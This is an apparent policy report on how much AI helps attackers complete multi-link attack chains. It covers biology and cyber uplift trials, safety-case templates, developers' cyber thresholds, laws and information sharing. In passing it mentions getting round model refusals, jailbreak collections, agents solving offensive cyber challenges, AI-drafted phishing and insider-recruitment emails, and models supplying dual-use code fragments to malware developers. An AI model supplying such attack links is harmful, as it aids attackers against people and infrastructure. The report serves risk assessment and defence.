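The clearest evidence that help with single steps need not lead people to complete the whole procedure comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together modelled a procedure with potential for misuse. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed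 the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

The results for single steps look better for AI, whose users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On the task with the clearest difference, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In a later analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

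They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps come in sequence, so these results aren't independent. If AI only persuades more people to start, more of them will probably reach each later step too.

In one task, participants first chose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 AI users with the right choice, but many of them had also requested wrong items. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, not 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

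Wrong advice from the models explains part of the failure that observers had blamed on poor manual skill. An evaluator who records the steps of an attack chain too imprecisely could likewise blame the wrong link.

The trial's age also limits what we can learn from it. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only after six weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Low completion rates also made any effect of AI harder to detect. Active Site had planned for rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 870 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

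Even the few participants who finished had not carried out a whole project, because the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members benefit if the measured effect is small, but it had no authority over the design, and Active Site had registered the main measure in advance. The trial suggests that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices reliable at the whole sequence, though they may still have had a substantial effect.

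Tests on a computer gave a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The two studies used different people and tasks, so physical work can't account for the whole gap between them. Still, predictions of laboratory completion based on the computer results would have been badly wrong.

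### Trials with computer attacks

The closest counterpart in computer security is a trial that AISI commissioned from Aguirre and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three complete attack chains. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants.

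As in the laboratory, AI helped novices most at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later step.

The two trials treated safeguards differently. Active Site used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. At RAND, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore tested a model together with its safeguards, and an attacker who got round the refusals might have gained more.

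Such a result can quickly become outdated. In April 2026, before the trial was published, RAND's own researchers gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and AI chatbots. The agents used newer models, but they also carried out the steps themselves, while the chatbots had only advised the participants.

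The researchers, not novices, ran the agents in the second test, despite its title. Their instructions required no real security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck, so a novice could plausibly have done the same on these challenges, which had no active defenders.

An agent can take over a link from a struggling novice only if the link is digital. The laboratory result may therefore become outdated sooner for some tasks than for others. Better models can already correct the novice's choice of materials, but the novice still has to do the physical work.

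It is less clear who gains most from AI. RAND estimated larger gains for novices, though its estimates were uncertain. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained from AI while less skilled ones did worse in a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 were human-only. If the teams chose whether to use AI, however, the two groups may have differed in other ways, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

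Asking participants whether AI helped them cannot replace comparing people who had AI with people who did not. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people expected less of AI after using it in a contest. Active Site's participants who had AI also lost confidence in it between the second and eighth weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

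Defenders can use AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people doing defensive work and found that AI reduced both missed intrusions and false alarms about phishing. A trial that gives AI only to the attackers may therefore overstate how much easier an attack becomes when defenders have it too.

### Testing one link

A trial of a whole chain needs many participants because few of them finish. A trial that assumes the earlier links have succeeded and tests only the next one needs fewer. For example, the attack in AISI's first ranges started inside the network, and the phishing experiments tested only whether someone clicked.

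Jan-Willem Bullée, a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, ran tests of this kind on the university's employees. According to the university's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), 40% installed potentially malicious software after a fake phone call. An evaluator would need about 200 people to test whether AI could raise that rate to 60%. This is less than a quarter of the number needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the completion rate for a whole chain.

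However, the 40% applies only under the conditions of the test. Bullée found that warning employees worked if the attack came soon afterwards. In a real chain, a clumsy earlier step might alert staff and make the call less likely to succeed. An earlier step could also give the attacker information that makes the call more convincing. Evaluators could measure both effects by testing the same link twice, once after a quiet earlier step and once after one that staff had noticed.

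A single-link test can also include an insider without corrupting anyone. The organisation can give a volunteer an ordinary employee's account or building pass and ask them to cooperate with the testers. This shows how much of the chain an attacker could skip with a willing insider's help. It doesn't show how often an attacker could find such a person, or whether AI would make the search easier.

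### Break-ins with permission

The University of Twente also tested social and physical links together. Trajce Dimkov, one of the creators of the Portunes model, lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff members, who agreed to chain the machines to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password. Students then tried to steal the laptops and succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to the university's account, *Stealing for science* (2012).

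A success rate of 50% per attempt could lead a defender to underestimate a persistent thief. If the students never took the same laptop twice, they eventually got all 30. For a spy, though, the theft would be only one link in the chain, because the password would still protect the data.

This design lets testers choose their own route through real buildings and staff, so it can reveal combinations that testing each link separately would miss. Dimkov's team also compared the exercises with records of actual thefts at two universities, and concluded in *Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) that cameras and access control played a limited role and that staff's security awareness mattered most. Theft records leave out failed attempts, which the exercises can count. But universities are open to the public, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to a guarded power station.

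These tests took place before modern AI, and the testers did not need it. To find out whether AI planning or deception would raise the success rate from 50% to 70%, an evaluator would have to randomly assign AI to some testers and run about 190 attempts, three times as many as at Twente. Each attempt might deceive someone.

*Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) warns that deceiving employees in a test can upset them, violate their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. It proposes two ways of running such tests with less impact on staff. At Twente, the security staff knew about the exercise in advance, so that no student would end up in jail. The 30 people with the laptops did not know its purpose, because Dimkov had told them it was a user survey. Students could also deceive colleagues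 who had not borrowed a laptop or agreed to anything.

Commercial tests can go much further wrong. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* describes a tester who repeatedly followed an employee home to try to get into their home network. The employee feared they were being stalked, called the police and later quit. This is one practitioner's recollection and can't show how common such conduct is, but a test can serve its purpose without it.

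The practitioner would leave deception out of the test. That protects staff, but it removes the link where AI deception would enter. A better compromise is to ask staff in advance whether they will take part in tests at unannounced times, ban threats and any contact at home, and tell people what happened promptly after each test. Consent may make staff more suspicious than usual, so the measured success rate would probably be somewhat lower than in a real attack.

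Outside review would also help. *Teaching Empirical Social-Science Research to Cybersecurity Students*, by Barth, Hartel and colleagues, describes a course in which an ethics board had to approve students' experiments on real subjects.

AI makes the privacy problem worse. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its phishing tests too simple, so it trains a language model on employees' correspondence and uses the model to write personalised messages. The test becomes more realistic only because the university uses employees' private conversations to deceive them.

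### Asking experts to join the results

No ethical test can measure how often an attacker would succeed in bribing a particular kind of employee, so someone has to estimate it. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an early public attempt to reason about the parts of an attack separately, divided the question of whether AI can help hackers by attack phase and type of attacker. SaferAI's Delphi study later put numbers on such judgements.

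The Active Site trial provides a rare check on expert predictions. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Because the numbers were small, these results are compatible with true rates of about 2 to 15% without AI and 1 to 13% with it. The first prediction could therefore still be right, but the second was clearly too high.

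Hong and colleagues also misjudged which tasks would be hard. They expected one task to depend on years of hands-on learning, but novices found it much easier than predicted, while two other tasks were harder than expected. This matters because experts often have to say which link in an attack chain is the bottleneck. If a panel estimates the difficulty of each link separately, before any test results come in, evaluators can at least find out later which estimates were wrong.

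### Arguing that a model is unable to help

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to turn partial results like these into a conclusion. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for cyberattacks based on "inability", the claim that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards.

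The argument starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it down by risk model, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer can't test this on real infrastructure, so it uses proxy tasks, safe exercises meant to require the same skills. In this example, the tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer then has to show that the model doesn't raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

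The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are all-or-nothing and suggest attaching probabilities to them. Those probabilities would multiply, as the probabilities of the links in an attack chain do.

For attack chains, the weak point in the argument is inferring low risk from a failed task. Goemans and colleagues write that the proxy tasks are adequate if failure "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. Read literally, this means that the AI's failure at one necessary link is enough to dismiss the risk. That follows only if the attacker can't get that link from another source.

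Suppose an attack has two links. With the model's help, a non-expert succeeds at the first 80% of the time, up from 10% without it. The second works only 2% of the time either way, because the model fails the proxy task for it. The model raises the chance of completing the chain from 0.2% to 1.6%, which a developer might reasonably call low. But if the attacker buys a tool that makes the second link work 90% of the time, the same model, with the same test scores, raises the chance from 9% to 72%. An insider who already has the access the second link was meant to obtain would have much the same effect.

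Insiders also make one shortcut in the template less reliable. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model unable to enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. But an attack that is very hard for a lone outsider may be easy for one working with an insider, so a model that fails to help the lone outsider could still supply the one link the pair lacks.

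Developers can repair the template by defining the attacker differently. They could include a non-expert who has bought a tool, or one who has an insider's help, and then test the model on the links that this attacker still needs. If they want to rely on the model's failure at one link, they should also claim that attackers have no affordable substitute for that link. The evidence for this claim would come from criminal prices, known insider cases and authorised exercises, since no test of the model could provide it.

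Such a claim can become false even if the model doesn't change, for instance when somebody starts selling the missing tool. Goemans and colleagues already ask developers to monitor threats and revise the case when circumstances change, and a new tool on the market should count as such a change. This is harder for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies people have downloaded.

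The evidence for inability was already weak. Goemans and colleagues warned that a shortage of reliable data on how much AI helps people would make an inability case less credible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches the same kind of argument, explicitly doesn't claim that the argument would be sound, even for near-term systems. RAND's trial has since supplied some of the missing data, but only for 2025 chatbots, which newer agents have already surpassed.

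The strongest models now also pass many of the proxy tasks, including all of Cybench and AISI's hardest range. Their developers can no longer argue that these models lack the digital skills, so they may instead argue that the human and physical links still protect the target. Whether that's true depends on whom the attacker knows and what the attacker can buy.

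## When does supplying one link count as dangerous?

A company that releases a model has to decide how much help with a single link is too much. Suppose an attack chain has five links, A to E, and people supply all of them except B, which a model supplies. Lawyers and researchers have three tests for whether that help matters, and applying them to the same attack can lead to different conclusions.

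### Three tests of contribution

Courts ordinarily use the but-for test to decide whether one thing caused another. Under this test, the model counts as a cause of the attack if the attack would have failed without it. That holds if the group had no other way to do B, but not if a freelancer would have done B for $200, because the attack would have gone ahead anyway.

The substantial-factor test is met if the model played a large enough part in causing the harm. US courts turned to this test partly for cases where the but-for test gives an absurd answer. In the textbook case, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, because the house would have burned down without it.

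The test is vague about what counts as substantial. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US case law, lists three considerations: how much other factors contributed, how much time passed, and whether someone only created a situation "harmless unless acted upon by other forces". Link B is often harmless in this way, so a court could call the model's contribution insubstantial even if the attack depended on it.

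The marginal-risk test measures how much the model added beyond the other tools available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about models that anyone can download. An analyst first identifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defences that existed without the model. The analyst then shows what the model adds, how easily defenders could handle it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

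| Who supplies B | Would the attack have failed without the model? | Was the model a substantial factor? | What did it add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model can | Yes | Probably | A great deal |
| The model, but a freelancer would do it for $200 | No | Arguably | $200 and some time |
| The group, after the model corrects its spelling | No | No | Almost nothing |
| The model, while four other replaceable suppliers provide A, C, D and E | No | Arguably | Almost nothing |

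In the last row, every link is necessary, but a rival would have supplied each one if the original supplier had not. Under the but-for and marginal-risk tests, none of the five contributions counts as dangerous, even though the attack would have been impossible without suppliers of this kind. They might count as dangerous only under the substantial-factor test, which sets no numerical threshold for how large a contribution must be.

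A developer also has to apply the tests before any attack happens, when it can only estimate probabilities. In the earlier calculation, AI raised a chain's chance of success from 0.006 to 0.018. If AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, two thirds of the successful attacks would have failed without it, so AI is probably a but-for cause of any given one.

Now take an easier chain, where AI raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50. Only 40% of the successes depend on AI, so any one successful attack would probably have succeeded without it. But in 1,000 attempts, this AI adds 200 successful attacks, while the first adds 12. A developer that applied the but-for test case by case would wrongly worry more about the first model.

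### How three developers word their cyber thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High, the lower of two cyber thresholds, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model can do this either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws, which is only part of a chain.

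OpenAI's High threshold therefore covers help at a bottleneck, but the word "scaling" excludes a model that only helps one group past the hardest link in one attack. OpenAI gives only two examples of bottlenecks, though its wording allows for others, such as deception.

A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can do all the work itself. It must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack end to end when given only a goal. OpenAI says it will halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

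OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, has three cyber tiers. The upper two closely follow High and Critical. The lowest includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations using known attack methodologies". That fairly describes what Claude did at Monterrey, where Dragos found well-known techniques throughout. By this wording, a model could do much of the technical work in a real intrusion and stay in the lowest tier. OpenAI also has safeguards for harms below its thresholds, so a low tier doesn't mean that OpenAI permits the help.

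Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a broader threshold. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives "sufficient" uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold doesn't require automation or a complete chain. This wording fits attack chains best, because improving one link can raise expected harm. But the framework doesn't quantify "sufficient", so two careful assessors could disagree about the same model.

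The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but has no cyber threshold. Anthropic addresses cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which it wrote for California's law and which sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

Anthropic also judges individual requests. It lists uses that Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers should stop, including manipulating power, water or other physical processes by digital means. The company also expects to block security assessments of industrial control systems until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. Under these rules, Anthropic can block help with a single link regardless of whether the model could help with the others.

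A developer might base a cyber threshold for a missing link on one of Anthropic's biology thresholds. That threshold applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier for a well-resourced group. Anthropic specifies the kind of specialist the group would otherwise have to recruit and compares the model with the best AI of 2023. A cyber version could describe a group that can already manage four links and apply to a model that replaces the specialist the group needs for the fifth.

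### Compared with what?

Developers choose different comparisons when they measure uplift.

| Rule | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's criterion for which risks to track | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI |
| Google's cyber threshold | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | The best AI models of 2023 |
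| Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum lists it | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic's rule for blocking searches for software flaws | Other widely available models |

The baselines for the last two comparisons change as new models reach the market, while the first three stay fixed. Suppose a group has a 0.5 probability of completing links A, C, D and E together and a 0.1 probability of completing B, so its chance of finishing the chain is 5%. Eight successive models then each add 0.1 to the probability of B, which raises the chance of finishing to 45%. Each developer can truthfully report that its release added only five percentage points to what was already possible. But the group's chance after the eighth release is 40 points higher than it was before the first.

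Fixed comparisons avoid this problem, but they become outdated in another way. If a free program can now do B, refusing to help with it protects nobody and inconveniences people who have a good reason to ask.

OpenAI and Google therefore consider other companies' models when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must also judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google can treat the presence of similarly capable models with weak safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk.

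Anthropic calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own share of it is small.

These conditions matter because every developer can make the same argument. If two companies offer equally good help with B, either can withdraw it without changing the group's chance of success, but that chance would fall back to 5% if both did. Anthropic cites a similar collective action problem as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what its competitors did.

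### Where persuasion and deception fit

The link AI supplies is often deception, which the thresholds cover poorly. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through rules for its products and investigations of misuse.

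The blogger thezvi found this reasoning unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to respond to many persuasion risks, but argued that OpenAI still has to do its part. He also quoted the Critical threshold that OpenAI had dropped, which described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. An attacker looking for an insider needs much less persuasive content. If one employee in 500 would agree, a patient recruiter may find that person long before a model can convince almost anyone, so models would have reached the old threshold too late for it to address this link.

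OpenAI's 2025 framework still included social engineering as part of "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research subject and set no threshold for it. Its newer framework covers "harmful manipulation", but the examples are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

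Google has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory. It applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. This could cover a model that reliably deceives the people who run critical equipment, but it probably doesn't cover one that deceives a single employee once, as the fraudsters did at Arup.

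Anthropic's cyber classifiers are supposed to block phishing that delivers malware. They do not cover ordinary fraud, or social engineering that involves no malware or other connection to hacking, although separate classifiers block some of this activity. A message that persuades someone to open a door would seem to fall under those separate classifiers, if any.

Two other companies cover deception more directly. Meta has a threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's second-lowest level, Medium, includes models that help low-skilled people with phishing and social engineering by automating parts of the work.

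Assessing deception and hacking separately can also hide their combined effect. Suppose a model triples the chance of success at both a deception link and a network link, making the whole attack nine times as likely. If a developer's threshold is a fivefold increase in the chance of an attack, neither team of assessors will report that the model has crossed it, because each sees only a threefold increase.

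### Mapping the stages where help matters

Developers can avoid some of these gaps by following the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, which advises them to start from the worst plausible outcomes and write scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The report also advises them to list the tools, skills and resources each attack requires, then find the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. Since the worst bottleneck can occur at any stage, the report suggests looking for it through planning workshops and simulated incidents. Developers can then match each scenario to a test and concentrate their safeguards on the most important barriers.

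This is bottleneck analysis, much as Google DeepMind researchers proposed it in 2025, and a developer could also apply it to human and physical links. But they recommend listing the stages with frameworks such as the Lockheed Martin kill chain and ATT&CK, so a developer could map every digital stage without checking whether the attackers have an insider.

The advice on finding bottlenecks also goes further than most developers' thresholds, which concern novices and fully automated attacks. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers still haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help. It also doesn't settle how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker.

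According to the report, the frameworks generally don't set thresholds for helping skilled attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. This is a serious omission for attack chains, because a group that is already good at four links gains the most from help with the fifth. Microsoft's highest level is a partial exception, since it includes enabling a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets.

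### What the laws count

The companies' voluntary policies preceded regulation in California, New York and the European Union, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for it. The resulting laws differ on whether having a human attacker in the chain affects what counts as dangerous.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines such risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't define "materially". OpenAI paraphrases the casualty threshold as more than 50 fatalities, omitting serious injuries.

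The act's phrase "materially contribute" can cover a single link for some weapons. The definition includes a model that provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For cyberattacks, it includes only conduct by the model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That part of the definition doesn't apply when people run the attack and use AI for one link, however much that link mattered.

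The act also has its own marginal-risk test, which excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can't use a rival's chatbot as the comparison, so the eight-model problem doesn't arise. The act separately excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

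The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with human attackers more directly. Under that version, harm by an "intervening human actor" would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

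The middle condition is hard to meet for an ordinary link. If one in 10,000 requests for B comes from an attacker, an attack is not a probable consequence of any particular answer. But out of a million answers, about 100 go to attackers. The result could depend on whether a court considers one answer or the whole release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The June clause therefore shows how lawmakers could word a substantial-factor test, but it isn't a reliable guide to developers' current duties.

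The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) places less weight on who completes the attack. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write risk scenarios, use state-of-the-art methods to model how a risk could become real, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must always consider cyber offence, which includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. Help with one link can therefore count even if people do the rest.

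The Code doesn't list which links a pathway must contain. A developer could satisfy the duty with a purely digital risk model like SaferAI's, or with one that includes a bribed employee. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, but mainly of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which may leave out a receptionist or a night-shift operator.

### Too early or too late

A threshold that counts partial help as dangerous risks covering nearly everything. Attackers also use translation programs, maps and spreadsheets, and some attacks would fail without them. In computer security, attackers and defenders often need the same skills, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. If only one in 10,000 requests for a given kind of help is malicious, refusing them all blocks 9,999 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and the attacker may then find the same help elsewhere.

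Anthropic already blocks a large fraction of requests that it considers low-risk, such as gathering public information about a network, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A partial-help threshold can also stop being informative. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, models could already write phishing emails as well as human experts, so a threshold at that level would now apply to almost every capable model.

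Thresholds that require the whole chain have the opposite problem, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests how quickly a company can reach one. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still preparing. The decisive evaluations had taken place over the previous few days. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

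"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached", and the lower threshold should already have triggered substantial safeguards. Even so, OpenAI was still working on the rewrite when it needed the new rules, though it had meant to finish beforehand.

A threshold that requires a model to carry out the whole attack chain without human intervention might never apply to a cyber-physical attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at each of four links from 30% to 90%, and a person hired to do the fifth succeeds 50% of the time. The chance of completing the chain rises from 0.4% to 33%, an 81-fold increase. The model still doesn't meet the threshold, and it can't while the fifth link needs somebody on site.

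As with safety cases, a threshold for partial help works better if it is set for a particular attacker and counts only help for which that attacker has no easy substitute. Replacing the one specialist a capable group lacks would count, but translation rarely would. Crossing the threshold could trigger closer testing before refusals, as the lower tiers do in several of the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed.

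## Where can a chain be broken, and who can see it?

An AI developer can withhold a link only if it recognises the request as part of an attack, and a request for one link often looks ordinary. Others see different parts of the same attack. The employer sees an employee, the bank sees a payment, and the police may eventually find a device. Each can stop the part it sees, sometimes without learning its purpose.

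| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests, and accounts that behave alike | Whether anyone used the answers | Refuse, ban accounts, warn others |
| Employer | A worker's documents, logins and conduct | Who is really doing the work | Check identity, limit access |
| Bank | Names, accounts and amounts | The real reason for a payment | Query or hold the payment |
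| Plant operator | Traffic on the control network, and the machines | Preparation elsewhere | Separate networks, monitor them, run the plant by hand |
| Police | Devices and records from several victims | Crimes that nobody has noticed | Make arrests, warn other targets |

### What the AI developer sees

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), these groups repeatedly added AI to their existing methods, and more of them now seemed to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that they typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

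Much of what malicious users ask for falls into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. In one case, accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminals were developing malware. The model refused openly malicious requests but supplied pieces of code that had legitimate uses, and OpenAI couldn't follow the code once it left its platform. In another case, each account in a Korean-language group worked on its own narrow technical task. Someone reviewing a single account would have seen little of the group's work, so OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately.

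A developer can also see a link before anyone else does. OpenAI banned a few accounts, probably in China, used to draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. The users also asked where US federal offices were and how to install face-swapping software. OpenAI thought they might be trying to recruit people with access, but it couldn't tell whether they had sent any of the emails. A recipient's employer would have learned of the offer only if the recipient mentioned it.

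The people who do the work may not see the sequence either. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented person. Its local staff apparently did not know this and did their research in good faith, so screening them for bad intentions would have found nothing. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the staff, not AI, produced much of what the centre published.

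Police usually get involved late, but they can see connections between victims. Greig reports that the roughly 70 companies in the Ohio indictment were spread over 17 states. Each would have seen only its own remote worker. Police who find a house full of work laptops can link employers that have no other reason to talk to one another.

### Putting the pieces together

Some of OpenAI's best findings came from matching its own records with those of other organizations. In a Chinese-language phishing case, at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages, so OpenAI could connect the requests made to ChatGPT with attacks that security companies were already tracking. OpenAI used a public report by Anthropic to link one propaganda operation to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. Its investigation into a Russian operation in Africa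 began with a lead from Meta, which OpenAI says also banned the operation's Facebook pages.

After a ban, OpenAI often shares "indicators" (identifying details such as email or web addresses) with other companies. It hasn't published figures on how many attacks this has prevented. The case of the group found using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggests that a ban at one company may not stop an attacker, though the group may have been using both all along.

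AI developers also have a formal channel for sharing information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The participants so far are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about model flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Recipients may use this information only for specified safety and security purposes.

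That list doesn't include fraud. A false CV or a flattering email to a potential insider would not obviously fit any of the three categories, although AI has supplied links of this kind. Companies can still share such things outside the agreement, as OpenAI does. The Forum keeps the scope narrow because broad sharing would overwhelm members with information of little value. That is sensible for flaws in models, where one report can be useful by itself, but a fragment of an attack chain may look worthless until somebody else supplies the next fragment.

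Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to real improvements, but gives no figures. It plans to include other AI developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. Employers, banks and plant operators do not take part in the exchange.

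Companies hesitate to share for legal reasons too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they will hold back if what they disclose can expose them to penalties or lawsuits, or trigger a duty to report an incident. They also worry about antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed US bill meant to keep that law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold reports that senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). One risk of an exemption is that rivals allowed to agree on which users to refuse could start agreeing on other things.

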